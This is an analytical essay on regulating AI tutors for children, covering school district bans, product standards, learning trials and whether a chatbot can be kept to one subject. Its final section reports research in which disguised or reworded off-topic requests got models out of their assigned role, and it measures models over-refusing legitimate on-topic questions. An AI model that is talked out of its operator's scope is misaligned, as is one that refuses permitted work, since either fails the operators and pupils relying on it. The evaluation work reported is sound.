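New York City's policy for 2026–27 is stricter. It bans all software with "student-facing" generative AI, meaning AI that pupils use themselves, from preschool classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. High-school pupils may use such software under supervision in career courses or in one of five pilots. The policy forbids companion chatbots in every grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels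 Put Students First* (2026).

| Pilot | Approved use | Expected time per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and use of evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Step-by-step coaching in mathematics | 20 minutes a week, in class and never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice with texts or videos the teacher has selected | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | AI applications made for particular assignments | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
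| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One period a week |

The city has approved each tool for a specific use and place, and for a limited time. Students may use Edia for practice in class but not for homework. The software is the same in both cases, so an app-store category can't distinguish them, but a teacher can enforce the rule. The pilots run in at most five classes per school, and a trained educator must supervise them directly.

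Playlab fits less well on an approved list. It seems to match one of the city's criteria, which favoured applications that teach teachers to create their own AI tools for pupils. If so, approving Playlab also allows tools that officials have never seen, and a teacher who builds one does much of an operator's job.

The exceptions depend on what individual pupils need. Pupils learning English keep the tools they need, and the ban doesn't apply to assistive technology in a disabled pupil's education plan. Officials gave the example of eye-tracking technology for pupils with cerebral palsy. The team that works on a disabled pupil's plan decides whether the technology is necessary. A national regulator would have to write a general exception, which might not cover the right children.

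According to News 12 New York, the city puts every tool through a ten-step review called ERMA before it reaches pupils. State law requires the vendor to sign an agreement about pupils' data. ERMA examines only privacy and security, and the city says it still has to build the capacity to judge "instructional effectiveness". A tool can therefore pass the standard review without anyone checking whether it teaches, much as the Miko 3 robot's certificate covered children's privacy but not its lessons.

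Officials applied educational criteria to the pilots, such as whether pupils do their own thinking. A coalition of parents and advocates still complained that the pilots lacked clear product evaluations and learning objectives, K-12 Dive reports. The city has promised a further review of all school technology and says it will bar any tool whose function isn't "mission-critical to learning". That would be a demanding test of a tool's purpose if officials took it literally, because teachers managed without most of these tools until recently.

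### Finding the AI in existing software

The city also has to remove AI from products that schools already use. Officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but did not name them, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The mayor's education adviser did mention two: Amira, a digital tutor that 222 schools use, and a reading curriculum from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. However, a spokesperson for the publisher said its elementary reading curriculum had no student-facing AI to turn off. Chalkbeat could not establish how officials would decide whether a company had removed enough AI from a product.

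There may be many more such products. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledged that companies add AI to existing software through updates, and told vendors they "absolutely must communicate that to us" (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). Mayor Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, objected that the city should start "at the source" instead of leaving teachers to work out afterwards whether their software complied.

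Until September, pupils in Los Angeles could use approved generative AI tools if they were at least 13, had completed lessons in digital citizenship and had reviewed the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive. Senior administrators then suspended access for all pupils for the 2026–27 school year. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that they did so without a school board vote and that some board members learned of the change at a committee meeting. One had thought the old policy was still in force. Teachers can still use AI on district devices.

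New York and Los Angeles have both reversed course on AI before. They blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within eight months New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Blocking one website was also simpler than restricting AI in 2026, when it was part of slide-design programs, translation tools and Google's search results. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries in those results, but pupils can hardly avoid seeing them.

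Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, doubts that a district can simply switch off generative AI. Kelly Clancy, who leads a group of New York parents wary of AI in schools, calls this "a lazy argument" against trying, and thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Klein (2026) interviewed both for *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

In August 2026, Google turned on a Gemini chatbot tab in Google Classroom by default for many school accounts. This applied only to schools that already gave pupils access to Gemini or a related product. Torney, who tests AI products for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that several administrators learned of the change afterwards. Torney adds that administrators could not allow Gemini for schoolwork while preventing pupils from using it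 to discuss personal or emotional problems. No one could turn off the AI in Google Search either.

In November, Google announced that it would reverse its default for schools. From 2027, its AI products will stay off for pupils until administrators "explicitly turn them on" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). Those products include Search, so pupils at a school that refuses the AI will see a message that Search is unavailable (McNeal, 2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*). A week later, the Los Angeles school district was still reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*).

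A school may well want its pupils to have a search engine without a chatbot, but it can approve only the combinations that companies sell. Even customers as large as New York and Los Angeles can do little more than negotiate or threaten to leave. A national regulator could order Google to separate the two products.

### England's product standards

England's Department for Education has concentrated on how products should behave. It updated its *Generative AI: product safety standards* for schools and colleges in January 2026. Several of the standards bear on purpose, monitoring and emotional attachment:

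- **Learning:** a product should guide pupils with hints and should not give them finished answers by default.
- **Filtering:** it should block harmful content throughout a conversation, even on a pupil's own phone if she has logged in through a school account.
- **Monitoring:** it should alert staff if a pupil seeks harmful content or discloses that she may be at risk, and give them reports that non-experts can understand.
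- **Distress:** it should recognise signs of distress and direct the pupil to human help.
- **Attachment:** it should not present itself as a person with feelings, flatter pupils or manipulate them into using it for longer.
- **Data:** its supplier should not use pupils' personal data commercially, including to train models, without a lawful basis.

Most of these standards are rules about a product's features. They can define education fairly loosely because a school has already decided to use the product for teaching. The standard on learning comes closest to testing a product's purpose, and an inspector could start to check it by typing in a homework question and seeing whether the product simply gives the answer.

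The monitoring standard works only if somebody receives the alert. English schools have a member of staff responsible for safeguarding, who can find the pupil and talk to her the same day. A company selling the same product to families would have to either alert a parent, who may be part of the problem, or employ its own staff to respond.

### School consent and the Edmodo case

American privacy law already contains a purpose limit for educational technology. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a company generally needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, lets a school consent on the parents' behalf, but only if the company uses the information for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. This permission comes from the FTC's guidance. The agency considered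 adding it to the privacy rule when it amended the rule in 2025, but decided not to.

The FTC enforced the limit in 2023 against Edmodo, a platform teachers used to run online classes, set assignments and message pupils. The agency alleged that Edmodo had relied on schools' consent while using children's information for advertising, which was not an educational purpose. It also alleged that Edmodo had not given schools the information they needed to consent properly, and had stated in its terms that schools were responsible for complying with the law.

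Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. Edmodo had already closed its American service. The settlement also barred it from requiring pupils to hand over more personal data than an educational activity needed. The FTC had not imposed that condition on such a company before.

A regulator can enforce a purpose limit, at least when the forbidden purpose is as distinct as advertising. The FTC had to establish how Edmodo had used the data, and companies keep records of such use. It did not have to judge the quality of Edmodo's lessons. A chatbot would raise harder cases. Using pupils' conversations to improve a company's mathematics tutor is arguably educational, but using them to help train a general-purpose model that the company sells to banks is much less so.

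The Edmodo rule also limits only what a company does with information. If a pupil tells Fraction Friend, the hypothetical mathematics tutor, that nobody sat with her at lunch, the tutor could discuss it with her for an hour without breaking the rule, as long as the company handled her data properly.

### What schools can do that a regulator can't

A school that contracts for a product can simply stop using it. New York City says it will do this if a company can't turn off its product's AI features. The city doesn't have to prove to a court that the product isn't educational, whereas a national regulator that barred the product from every home could expect a lawsuit. Schools also issue accounts and run networks, so they can block some products and see what pupils do with others. They also know each pupil's age, so they don't need age assurance.

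The supervising teacher may be the most important part of how approved lists work. A school can approve a maths tool such as Fraction Friend even though it can write love poems, if a teacher is likely to notice a pupil asking for one. The teacher can also tell whether a conversation about football is a distraction or a sensible way into a lesson on percentages. A regulator would need the product to make these judgements by itself, or would have to ban conversations about football altogether.

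Even with these advantages, New York officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI their 1,600 schools were using, and they declined to release the results of their own survey. A national regulator would be responsible for far more children and would have less information to start with.

Schools lose most of their control when pupils switch to their own devices. The Los Angeles suspension covers only district-owned devices. Officials there can track AI use on a pupil's own laptop while she is logged into her school account, but she can log out. New York's guidance has nothing specific about AI use outside school, according to Chalkbeat, and Samuels has asked parents to help. Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025) reports that many educators said there was no way to stop children using ChatGPT on personal devices.

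Parents can supervise at home, but they often underestimate how much their children use AI, and few can watch every conversation. A strict school list may also leave children with worse choices in the evening. New York's approved mathematics coach is for classroom practice only, so a pupil stuck on her homework can't use it, but she can probably still open ChatGPT on her phone.

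## What could "educational" mean for a system that can answer anything?

A teacher can usually tell whether a chatbot is helping a pupil learn, but a law that covers children's own phones has to define "educational". It could base the definition on a system's declared purpose, design, range, use or effect. Each would lead to a different clause, and a company could satisfy most of them cheaply.

### Four clauses that leave out learning

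The simplest clause relies on the operator's declaration:

> An AI product is educational if its operator offers and markets it to children for learning.

This would catch a company that openly sells AI friends to ten-year-olds, but it would miss one that changed its label, for example by calling its companion chatbot a conversation coach. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, see the same weakness in the European Union's reliance on a provider's "intended purpose". They warn that providers could pretend to have a specific purpose to keep their systems out of the high-risk category.

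Legislators could look at the design instead:

> An AI product is educational if its operator built it to teach a named subject to children of a named age and it guides them towards answers before giving any.

This would rule out companions and homework machines, and an inspector could check it by reading the standing instructions and typing in a few exercises. Naming an age makes sense because AI's effects on learning vary with a child's age and the skills she is developing, according to *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026). But the clause would allow a tutor that follows good teaching principles and teaches nothing. A company could also meet it on paper by adding a line telling the model to act as a patient tutor.

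A clause about range would limit what the product can discuss:

> An AI product is educational if it can respond only on the subjects that its operator has registered.

A test based on subject matter would exclude general chatbots and most companions. It would allow a product that writes out a pupil's whole mathematics worksheet, since every answer is on the subject. The result also depends on how broadly the operator describes the subject, as with New York's "specified purpose". A company could register "English literature", for example, which would allow conversations about love, loneliness and revenge. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that the same system looks very general if its use case is described as "social media" and much narrower if it is described as predicting the next word.

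The remaining clause of this kind would depend on children's behaviour:

> An AI product is educational if children use it mainly for learning.

A test of whether children mainly use a product for education would catch a tutor that most pupils used as a late-night friend, however it was labelled. But a regulator couldn't apply the test before launch, when the product has no users, and afterwards somebody would have to sort through children's conversations. The test would also allow a product that a tenth of its users confide in every night, and a company could raise its educational share by ending every chat with a three-question quiz.

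### Two tutors built on one model

An effect clause would cover what parents probably care about most:

> An AI product is educational if children who have used it later do better without it than similar children who never had it.

A field experiment at a large Turkish high school shows how much this can differ from the other tests. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand pupils mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, and a journal published the results in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions each. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems with their books and laptops closed.

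The classes differed only in the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. Another had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions contained the current problem and told the model to act as a tutor. The last group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same window and model. Its instructions also contained the correct solution, pupils' common mistakes and teachers' advice on responding to them, and told the model to give hints without giving away the answer.

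| Pupils practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the textbook group, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam, so its better design removed the harm but did not improve exam results. Scores are average shares of the available marks, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

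The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 gave the right answer only about half the time, so its mistakes might have caused the poor exam results. To check, the researchers compared problems it often got wrong with problems it usually got right. They concluded that the main cause was pupils using it as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy would not stop pupils from relying on them in this way.

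GPT Base would satisfy a declaration clause, and it even had instructions to tutor. GPT Tutor differed in the work teachers had put into each practice problem, which a company could easily skip to save money.

Pupils' opinions would be poor evidence for a regulator. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better in the exam. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found a similar gap between perceived and actual learning in an online experiment, where beginners rated explanations as more effective than seeing only the correct answer, but the explanations did not reliably improve their learning.

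### What other trials have found

The value of an effect clause depends on the evidence a regulator accepts. A Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, published in November 2026, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52 met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. The most recent batch contained 201 randomised trials or similar studies, and just 32 qualified. A company could therefore cite a trial that falls short of this standard. It could also cite a favourable summary of many studies, but *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that found recent summaries of this kind fatally flawed.

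Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. One of the larger studies they describe used 3.2 million records from an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their odds of answering the easily pasted problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the problems with graphs.

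The review gives less support to the idea that a product built for education teaches better than a general one. In a German study of 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9, pupils learned no more from chatbots with added prompts about motivation or study strategies than from standard ChatGPT. American college students who got the correct answer and an explanation immediately did better on a later test than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. This second result raises doubts about a design clause that requires hints, although the students were adults.

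Other studies also disagree about whether guidance helps. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which undergraduates given a structured way of prompting the AI scored far higher than those given only slides, while unguided AI made almost no difference. In another trial, neither guided nor unrestricted access to AI changed exam results.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the longest school trial so far, tested a decent product in ordinary use at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Randomly chosen grades used Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) a year in mathematics. A good human tutor can raise scores by about a third of a standard deviation.

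The gains were about what Khan Academy produces without the AI. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. So Khanmigo would pass an effect clause if the law required comparing the whole package with ordinary remedial lessons, but might fail if the law required comparing it with the same website without the chatbot. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial that made the second comparison, with more than 6,000 pupils in the same district. Pupils with an AI tutor progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, though they were more accurate on the questions they attempted.

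A good result can also depend on people who aren't part of the product. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which 66.2% of pupils helped by an AI tutor got the first question of the next unit right, compared with 60.7% of those helped by a human tutor alone. But human tutors checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. In Sierra Leone, classes that used a guided-learning feature of Google's general chatbot, Gemini, gained about a quarter of a standard deviation in eight weeks. Their teachers set the objectives, and the pupils worked in pairs. Neither trial shows what a child working alone would learn from the same software.

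The choice of outcome matters just as much. Walker and colleagues describe a two-week trial in which AI companions improved university students' confidence in social situations. If the law counted social skills as education, a company that makes AI companions could pass the test with a similar trial, even though this test looks the hardest to cheat.

### Why trials can't approve each release

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with timing. Credible evidence arrives long after a product does (evaluation lag), and the product changes in the meantime (intervention drift). Both happened in the Tennessee trial. In January 2026, during the trial's second year, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default instead of waiting for a click. By the time Oreopoulos and Low published their results in August, Khan Academy had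 redesigned it again.

Harrison and colleagues suggest small, fast trials that teachers can repeat. They tested Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, in English secondary schools over four weeks. Pupils who used it averaged about 14 marks out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.4 for pupils who revised in their own way. But 285 of the 929 pupils who started never took the final test, and more of them were in the control group. A regulator could reasonably accept this as a promising early result, but it would be a weak basis for legal approval.

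Keeping one trial running permanently would save the time it takes to set up a new one. *StudentBench* (2026) added new AI tutors to an experiment as they became available and randomly assigned each student to one of them, a human tutor or no tutoring. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The students were preparing for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, so a regulator would need a children's version, with parents' consent and separate groups for different ages and subjects. Even then, the regulator would have to wait until enough children had used each tutor and taken a test.

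Harrison and colleagues also argue that, as far as teaching is concerned, not every software update creates a new product. The underlying model may change every few months while the method, such as asking pupils to explain their mistakes, stays the same. A law could therefore require a trial of the method every few years and a quicker technical check of each release. Trials of broad programmes would be less useful here. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered everything from coaches that withhold answers to assistants that explain deadlines, so its favourable result doesn't show that any one of them works.

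### Purpose limits on the model itself

All these clauses apply to a finished product. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to attach the purpose to the model earlier, when a developer trains it. They start from purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law under which a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. The principle loses its force once a developer has used the data to train an anonymous model.

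Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of a hospital research group that trains a model on patients' voices to help diagnose depression. The group could sell the model to an insurer, which could then run it on recordings of people who phone to apply for cover. The rule they propose would forbid this. Developers could train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected, and buyers would have to keep to the same purposes.

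They would also require developers to consider how others might misuse a model and to enter riskier models in a public register. A supervisory authority, not the provider alone, would decide what a system's purpose is. They leave open whether the law should list good and bad purposes, but mention a proposed European law on health data as a possible example to follow. That proposal listed permitted purposes, including education and public health statistics, and forbidden ones, including decisions to exclude people from insurance benefits.

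The rule suits a voice model that does one job, but it fits a general-purpose model badly because people wrote its training text for many different reasons. Under a strict reading, even Fraction Friend, the hypothetical mathematics tutor, would be unlawful, since hardly any of those people were writing to help build a mathematics tutor. The rule forbids nothing if it is read loosely, because the purposes are so varied.

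Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, add that a rule for the general model itself would have little basis, because the model's many uses share only technical features, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. These features don't show whether a child is learning fractions or confiding in a machine. They therefore recommend regulating particular uses and their effects.

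The procedural parts of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal are the most useful for children's products. An operator could publicly register its product's purpose, and an outside authority could compare the entry with what the product does.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a twelve-year-old tells Fraction Friend that two boys keep tripping her on the stairs. Under a range clause, the tutor would have to reply that it can only discuss fractions, which would be a terrible answer. Under a design clause with an exception for distress, it could say that this is serious, urge her to tell an adult she trusts and give her a helpline number. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for disadvantaged students that combined a ban on supplying answers with clear safety and escalation rules.

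Some parents would want the tutor to give one reply and a phone number, while others would rather their child talked to a chatbot for half an hour than to nobody. Allowing only a short reply seems the better legal rule, because a company could use an unlimited exception to sell a companion chatbot that includes a little arithmetic.

A language tutor with a persona causes a different problem. A French tutor might play Amélie, a baker in Paris, and ask pupils about their families and weekends. Beginners need to practise exactly these conversations, so a range clause would do very little to stop a lonely child from using the tutor for company. The design clause could let the tutor stay in character during a lesson but stop it from telling the child it missed him or starting conversations at bedtime. That is more permissive than New York's ban on human-like features, which would probably rule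 out a chatbot that speaks as Lincoln. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether the tutor should remember the name of the child's dog, since this would improve the conversation but also strengthen the child's attachment.

Learning and play are hard to separate in a coding game. A ten-year-old asks an AI to make a game about cats with lasers, and it writes all the code. She then plays for two hours, so the product might fail a use clause. Walker and colleagues describe a study of 24 Canadian undergraduates in which beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the task but often didn't understand the code. A design clause could require the child to write or change some of the code herself. An enthusiast would reply that seeing her own idea work makes a child want to learn programming, and that describing a program clearly is a skill in itself. Under a range clause,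 a coding tutor that never leaves its subject could still write her a program that pretends to be her friend.

Sex education divides people most, and the disagreement has little to do with AI. If a thirteen-year-old asks a biology tutor how contraception works, the question is on the subject, but many parents would want to answer it themselves. The clause that names a subject and an age could refer to the local school curriculum, but curricula vary, and a company that sells everywhere might remove the topic. A switch for parents would respect families' values, as the think tank proposal for parental control over ChatGPT would, but it could also keep a child from learning that what an adult is doing to her is abuse. The law could leave most of the topic to parents and still require every product to answer questions about abuse and point the child to help.

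Finally, a pupil asks an English tutor for 600 words on ambition in *Macbeth*. Unlike the bullied girl's message, which deserves an answer but fails the range clause, this request satisfies the clauses on declaration, range and use because it is about literature and for school. But granting it may leave the pupil worse off. In a small study that Walker and colleagues include, 83% of people who wrote an essay with a chatbot couldn't quote a line from it afterwards, compared with 11% of those who used a search engine or no tools.

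Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some of them with AI. The AI group knew more about the topic, even a week later. But students who had mainly used the AI to draft text wrote better essays only while they had it. Those who had used it to explain ideas kept more of their gains. Because students chose how to use the AI, this comparison can't prove that drafting caused the difference.

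A design clause could, by default, forbid an AI tutor from giving pupils finished essays. Many teachers would object that they often hand out model essays, and that a pupil can learn a lot by comparing one with her own draft. The tutor could provide a model essay on a different question, or wait until she has submitted a draft.

### A composite definition

The most defensible definition combines parts of all five tests and leaves the decision to somebody other than the operator. It might read:

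> An AI product is educational for children of a stated age if an independent body finds that:
>
> 1. the operator has published the subject, the age group and what children should learn;
> 2. the product makes the child do the thinking, and by default does not produce work she could hand in as her own;
> 3. the product does not present itself as the child's friend, and any character it plays stays within the lesson;
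> 4. the product keeps to the published subject, except to reply briefly and direct the child to human help when she seems to be in distress or danger;
> 5. the operator reports every change to the product's model or instructions and how children use it, and within two years shows, in a randomised trial that ends with a test taken without help, that children learn at least as much as they would without the product.

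The last condition is deliberately modest because a rule that demanded better results than ordinary practice would have excluded GPT Tutor, and few companies could meet it for every age and subject. The condition would still exclude GPT Base, but a product that failed it could be on the market for up to two years before anyone found out.

A "no less" standard is also easier to meet with a poor trial, because a small study rarely detects a difference. The law would have to specify how much harm a trial must rule out. StudentBench treats two kinds of tutoring as equivalent if their results differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. GPT Base lowered exam scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a tutor that did just as much damage could pass a large enough trial under that margin. A stricter margin would require more pupils and more money, which would favour big companies.

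The definition would exclude ChatGPT in its usual form, even for a pupil who uses it well, unless OpenAI offered children a version for each subject. It also favours hints over answers, though the evidence for this is mixed, and somebody would still have to decide what a biology tutor may tell a thirteen-year-old. The independent body could settle some of these questions as cases came up, provided it published its reasons. The fourth condition is different because it depends on whether an operator can keep a general-purpose model on one subject while a child tries to change the subject.

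## Can a chatbot or agent be kept to one purpose?

A general-purpose model that a company rents to teach fractions can also write love poems, so a scope restriction has to make the model refuse things it can do. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) argues that this is harder than getting a model to refuse dangerous requests, because the requested content is harmless and the user can see that the model could produce it.

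### Four ways to restrict a chatbot

The easiest method is a written instruction. The operator of Fraction Friend, the hypothetical mathematics tutor, instructs the model to discuss only fractions and decline everything else. The model bases its reply on both this instruction and the child's messages. Makers train their models to give the operator's words priority, but nothing guarantees that a model will do so.

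Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested how well such instructions worked on the small models of the time. In one test, they told Mistral 7B to answer only mathematics and programming requests. It refused only about a third of the requests in one group of unrelated tasks and 28% in another. It also refused 16% of the requests it was supposed to answer.

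A second method puts a separate classifier in front of the chatbot. The classifier, usually a much smaller model, reads the operator's instructions and the child's message and estimates how likely the message is to be off topic. The operator sets the threshold above which the system refuses. A lower threshold blocks more off-topic requests, such as those for love poems, but also more on-topic ones, such as oddly worded questions about fractions.

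Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built classifiers of this kind for Singapore's government technology agency. They had no real users yet, so they asked GPT-4o to invent instructions, requests that fit them and requests that didn't. On invented requests held back for testing, their best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic ones, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off topic. The same classifier caught only 74% to 83% of harmful requests that the researchers took from three outside collections and paired with randomly chosen instructions.

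A classifier is fast, taking about 0.03 seconds per request in this case. But Chua and colleagues warn that "off-topic" means less when the purpose is very open. Requests would be easier to classify if the purpose were "fractions" than if it were "English literature". They also list longer conversations as an unsolved difficulty. Whether a message such as "yes, go on" is on topic depends on what came before it.

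Newer classifiers use the model's internal activity. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes one that records this activity during permitted requests, then flags any request that produces a noticeably different pattern. Developers need examples only of permitted requests, which helps because nobody can list everything a child might ask.

The third method is further training. Yunis and colleagues trained their models on examples of permitted tasks with proper answers, and of other tasks with the answer "I cannot answer that." Afterwards, the mathematics and programming model refused 99% of requests for the kinds of task it had been trained to refuse, but only 52% of requests for kinds that were not in the training examples. Another technique, circuit breakers, disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests. It raised those figures to 100% and 96%,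 but the model still refused 16% of permitted requests, and the researchers found the technique hard to tune.

These models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The study shows that a restriction can be quite specific, such as allowing summaries of news but not of anything else, and that the variety of refusals matters more than the number. A company training a tutor for eleven-year-olds would need examples of the many ways eleven-year-olds go off topic. A company that only rents its model may not be able to retrain it.

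The last method is to build a smaller or more tightly curated system. At the extreme, the company could return to an arithmetic program with stored exercises and hints. Such a program can't hold a conversation, so it can't discuss a divorce, but it also can't work out why a particular child keeps adding the denominators.

*ECNUClaw* (2026), a study companion for school pupils, sorts their messages into seven educational categories and steers anything it can't classify back to learning. It uses a fixed collection of age-appropriate material and a short list of tools, none of which can browse the web. But when a pupil asks for emotional support, it passes the message to a companion configured for that purpose. Even a closed system can therefore allow the conversations that a purpose rule is meant to prevent, if its designers consider them part of education.

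A curated library doesn't limit what the model already knows. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look up a document and answer from it. They generated thousands of questions that seem relevant to a news article but can't be answered from it, because models often invent an answer to such questions instead of saying the article doesn't have one. Giving Fraction Friend an approved textbook would improve its lessons, but the tutor could still give answers that aren't in the textbook.

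### How often models leave their subject

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well general-purpose models follow detailed instructions to stay within one job. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, although the agents only answered questions in these tests. Each set listed what the agent should and shouldn't do, gave rules for resisting manipulation and included examples of good refusals. They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in all 21 roles.

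Lei's team gave each agent 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 plainly outside it. The outside questions were factual exam questions, so a correct answer was easy to recognise. The team also gave each agent disguised versions of the same questions, and repeated the whole test in Chinese and Hindi.

They recorded the share of on-topic requests that a model accepted, the share of plain off-topic requests it refused and the share of disguised ones it refused. They then averaged the two refusal rates and combined the result with the acceptance rate in a single score, using a harmonic mean:

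> score = 2 × acceptance × refusal ÷ (acceptance + refusal)

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A chatbot that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that answers everything.

Three of the larger models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, failed to refuse about 12% of plain off-topic requests and about 83% of disguised ones on average. The paper's text gives the second figure as about 71%, but its results table shows that 71 is the increase in percentage points. Across the 12 models in the main English comparison, the average refusal rates work out at about 70% for plain requests and 26% for disguised ones.

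Using a smaller general-purpose model made the restriction less effective. The smallest Qwen-3 model refused only 37% of plain off-topic requests and 2% of disguised ones. It was less capable at most tasks, including detecting requests outside its instructions.

Otherwise, the results are hard to predict from a model's size or type. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 refused 24% of disguised requests when it answered directly and 93% when it reasoned first. In the slightly larger 32-billion version, reasoning first lowered the refusal rate from 17% to 4%. An operator would have to test the exact model and settings it planned to use.

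The best commercial models of 2025 did far better. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of disguised requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% and GPT-5 refused 63%. Lei and colleagues still got leading commercial models to answer a coding question outside their role by rewording it further. Newer models have since replaced these and may well do better.

Answering one off-topic request also made a model more likely to answer others. In one test, Llama-3.3 acted as a personnel department's assistant and refused nearly 100% of plain off-topic requests. After researchers got it to answer a disguised one, it refused only 53%. If a tutor behaves the same way, a child who gets it to chat about football once will find it easier to keep it chatting.

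Better prompting helped a good deal. One technique adds a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to focus on the operator's instructions. Another asks the model to restate the request in its simplest form before responding. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised requests instead of 4%, and its overall score rose from 54 to 95. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model's score rose from 65 to 92.

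The same reminder made other models refuse more on-topic requests. Gemma-3 27B's acceptance rate for these requests fell from 74% to 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 97% to 57%. A tutor built on Gemma would have refused most of a child's on-topic questions. If an operator reported only how often its tutor refused off-topic requests, a nearly useless tutor could look excellent.

### A day of requests to Fraction Friend

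Suppose Fraction Friend receives 20,000 requests a day, of which 19,000 are about fractions, 900 are plainly off-topic, and 100 are off-topic but disguised. Suppose also that the tutor runs on Qwen-3 235B and performs as that model did in OffTopicEval. There, the model accepted 99.05% of on-topic requests, and it refused 99.32% of plainly off-topic requests and 28.70% of disguised ones.

- **Plain off-topic requests:** the tutor answers 0.68% of 900, or about 6.
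- **Disguised requests:** it answers 71.30% of 100, or about 71.
- **Proper requests:** it refuses 0.95% of 19,000, or about 180.

About 77 off-topic requests get through, nearly all of them disguised. More than twice as many children ask a proper question and are refused. The refusal rate for proper questions is below 1%, but there are so many of them that even this low rate produces many refusals.

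The same calculation for other models shows how different the trade-off can be.

| Model | Off-topic requests answered | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 77 | 180 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 180 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 996 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 368 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3 70B with the reminder | 29 | 325 |

A legislator worried about companion chatbots might prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered almost no off-topic questions, while a teacher with thirty pupils might prefer Claude Opus 4.1, because a tutor that refuses one on-topic question in twenty soon becomes annoying. An approval test would have to set one limit for answering off-topic questions and another for refusing on-topic ones.

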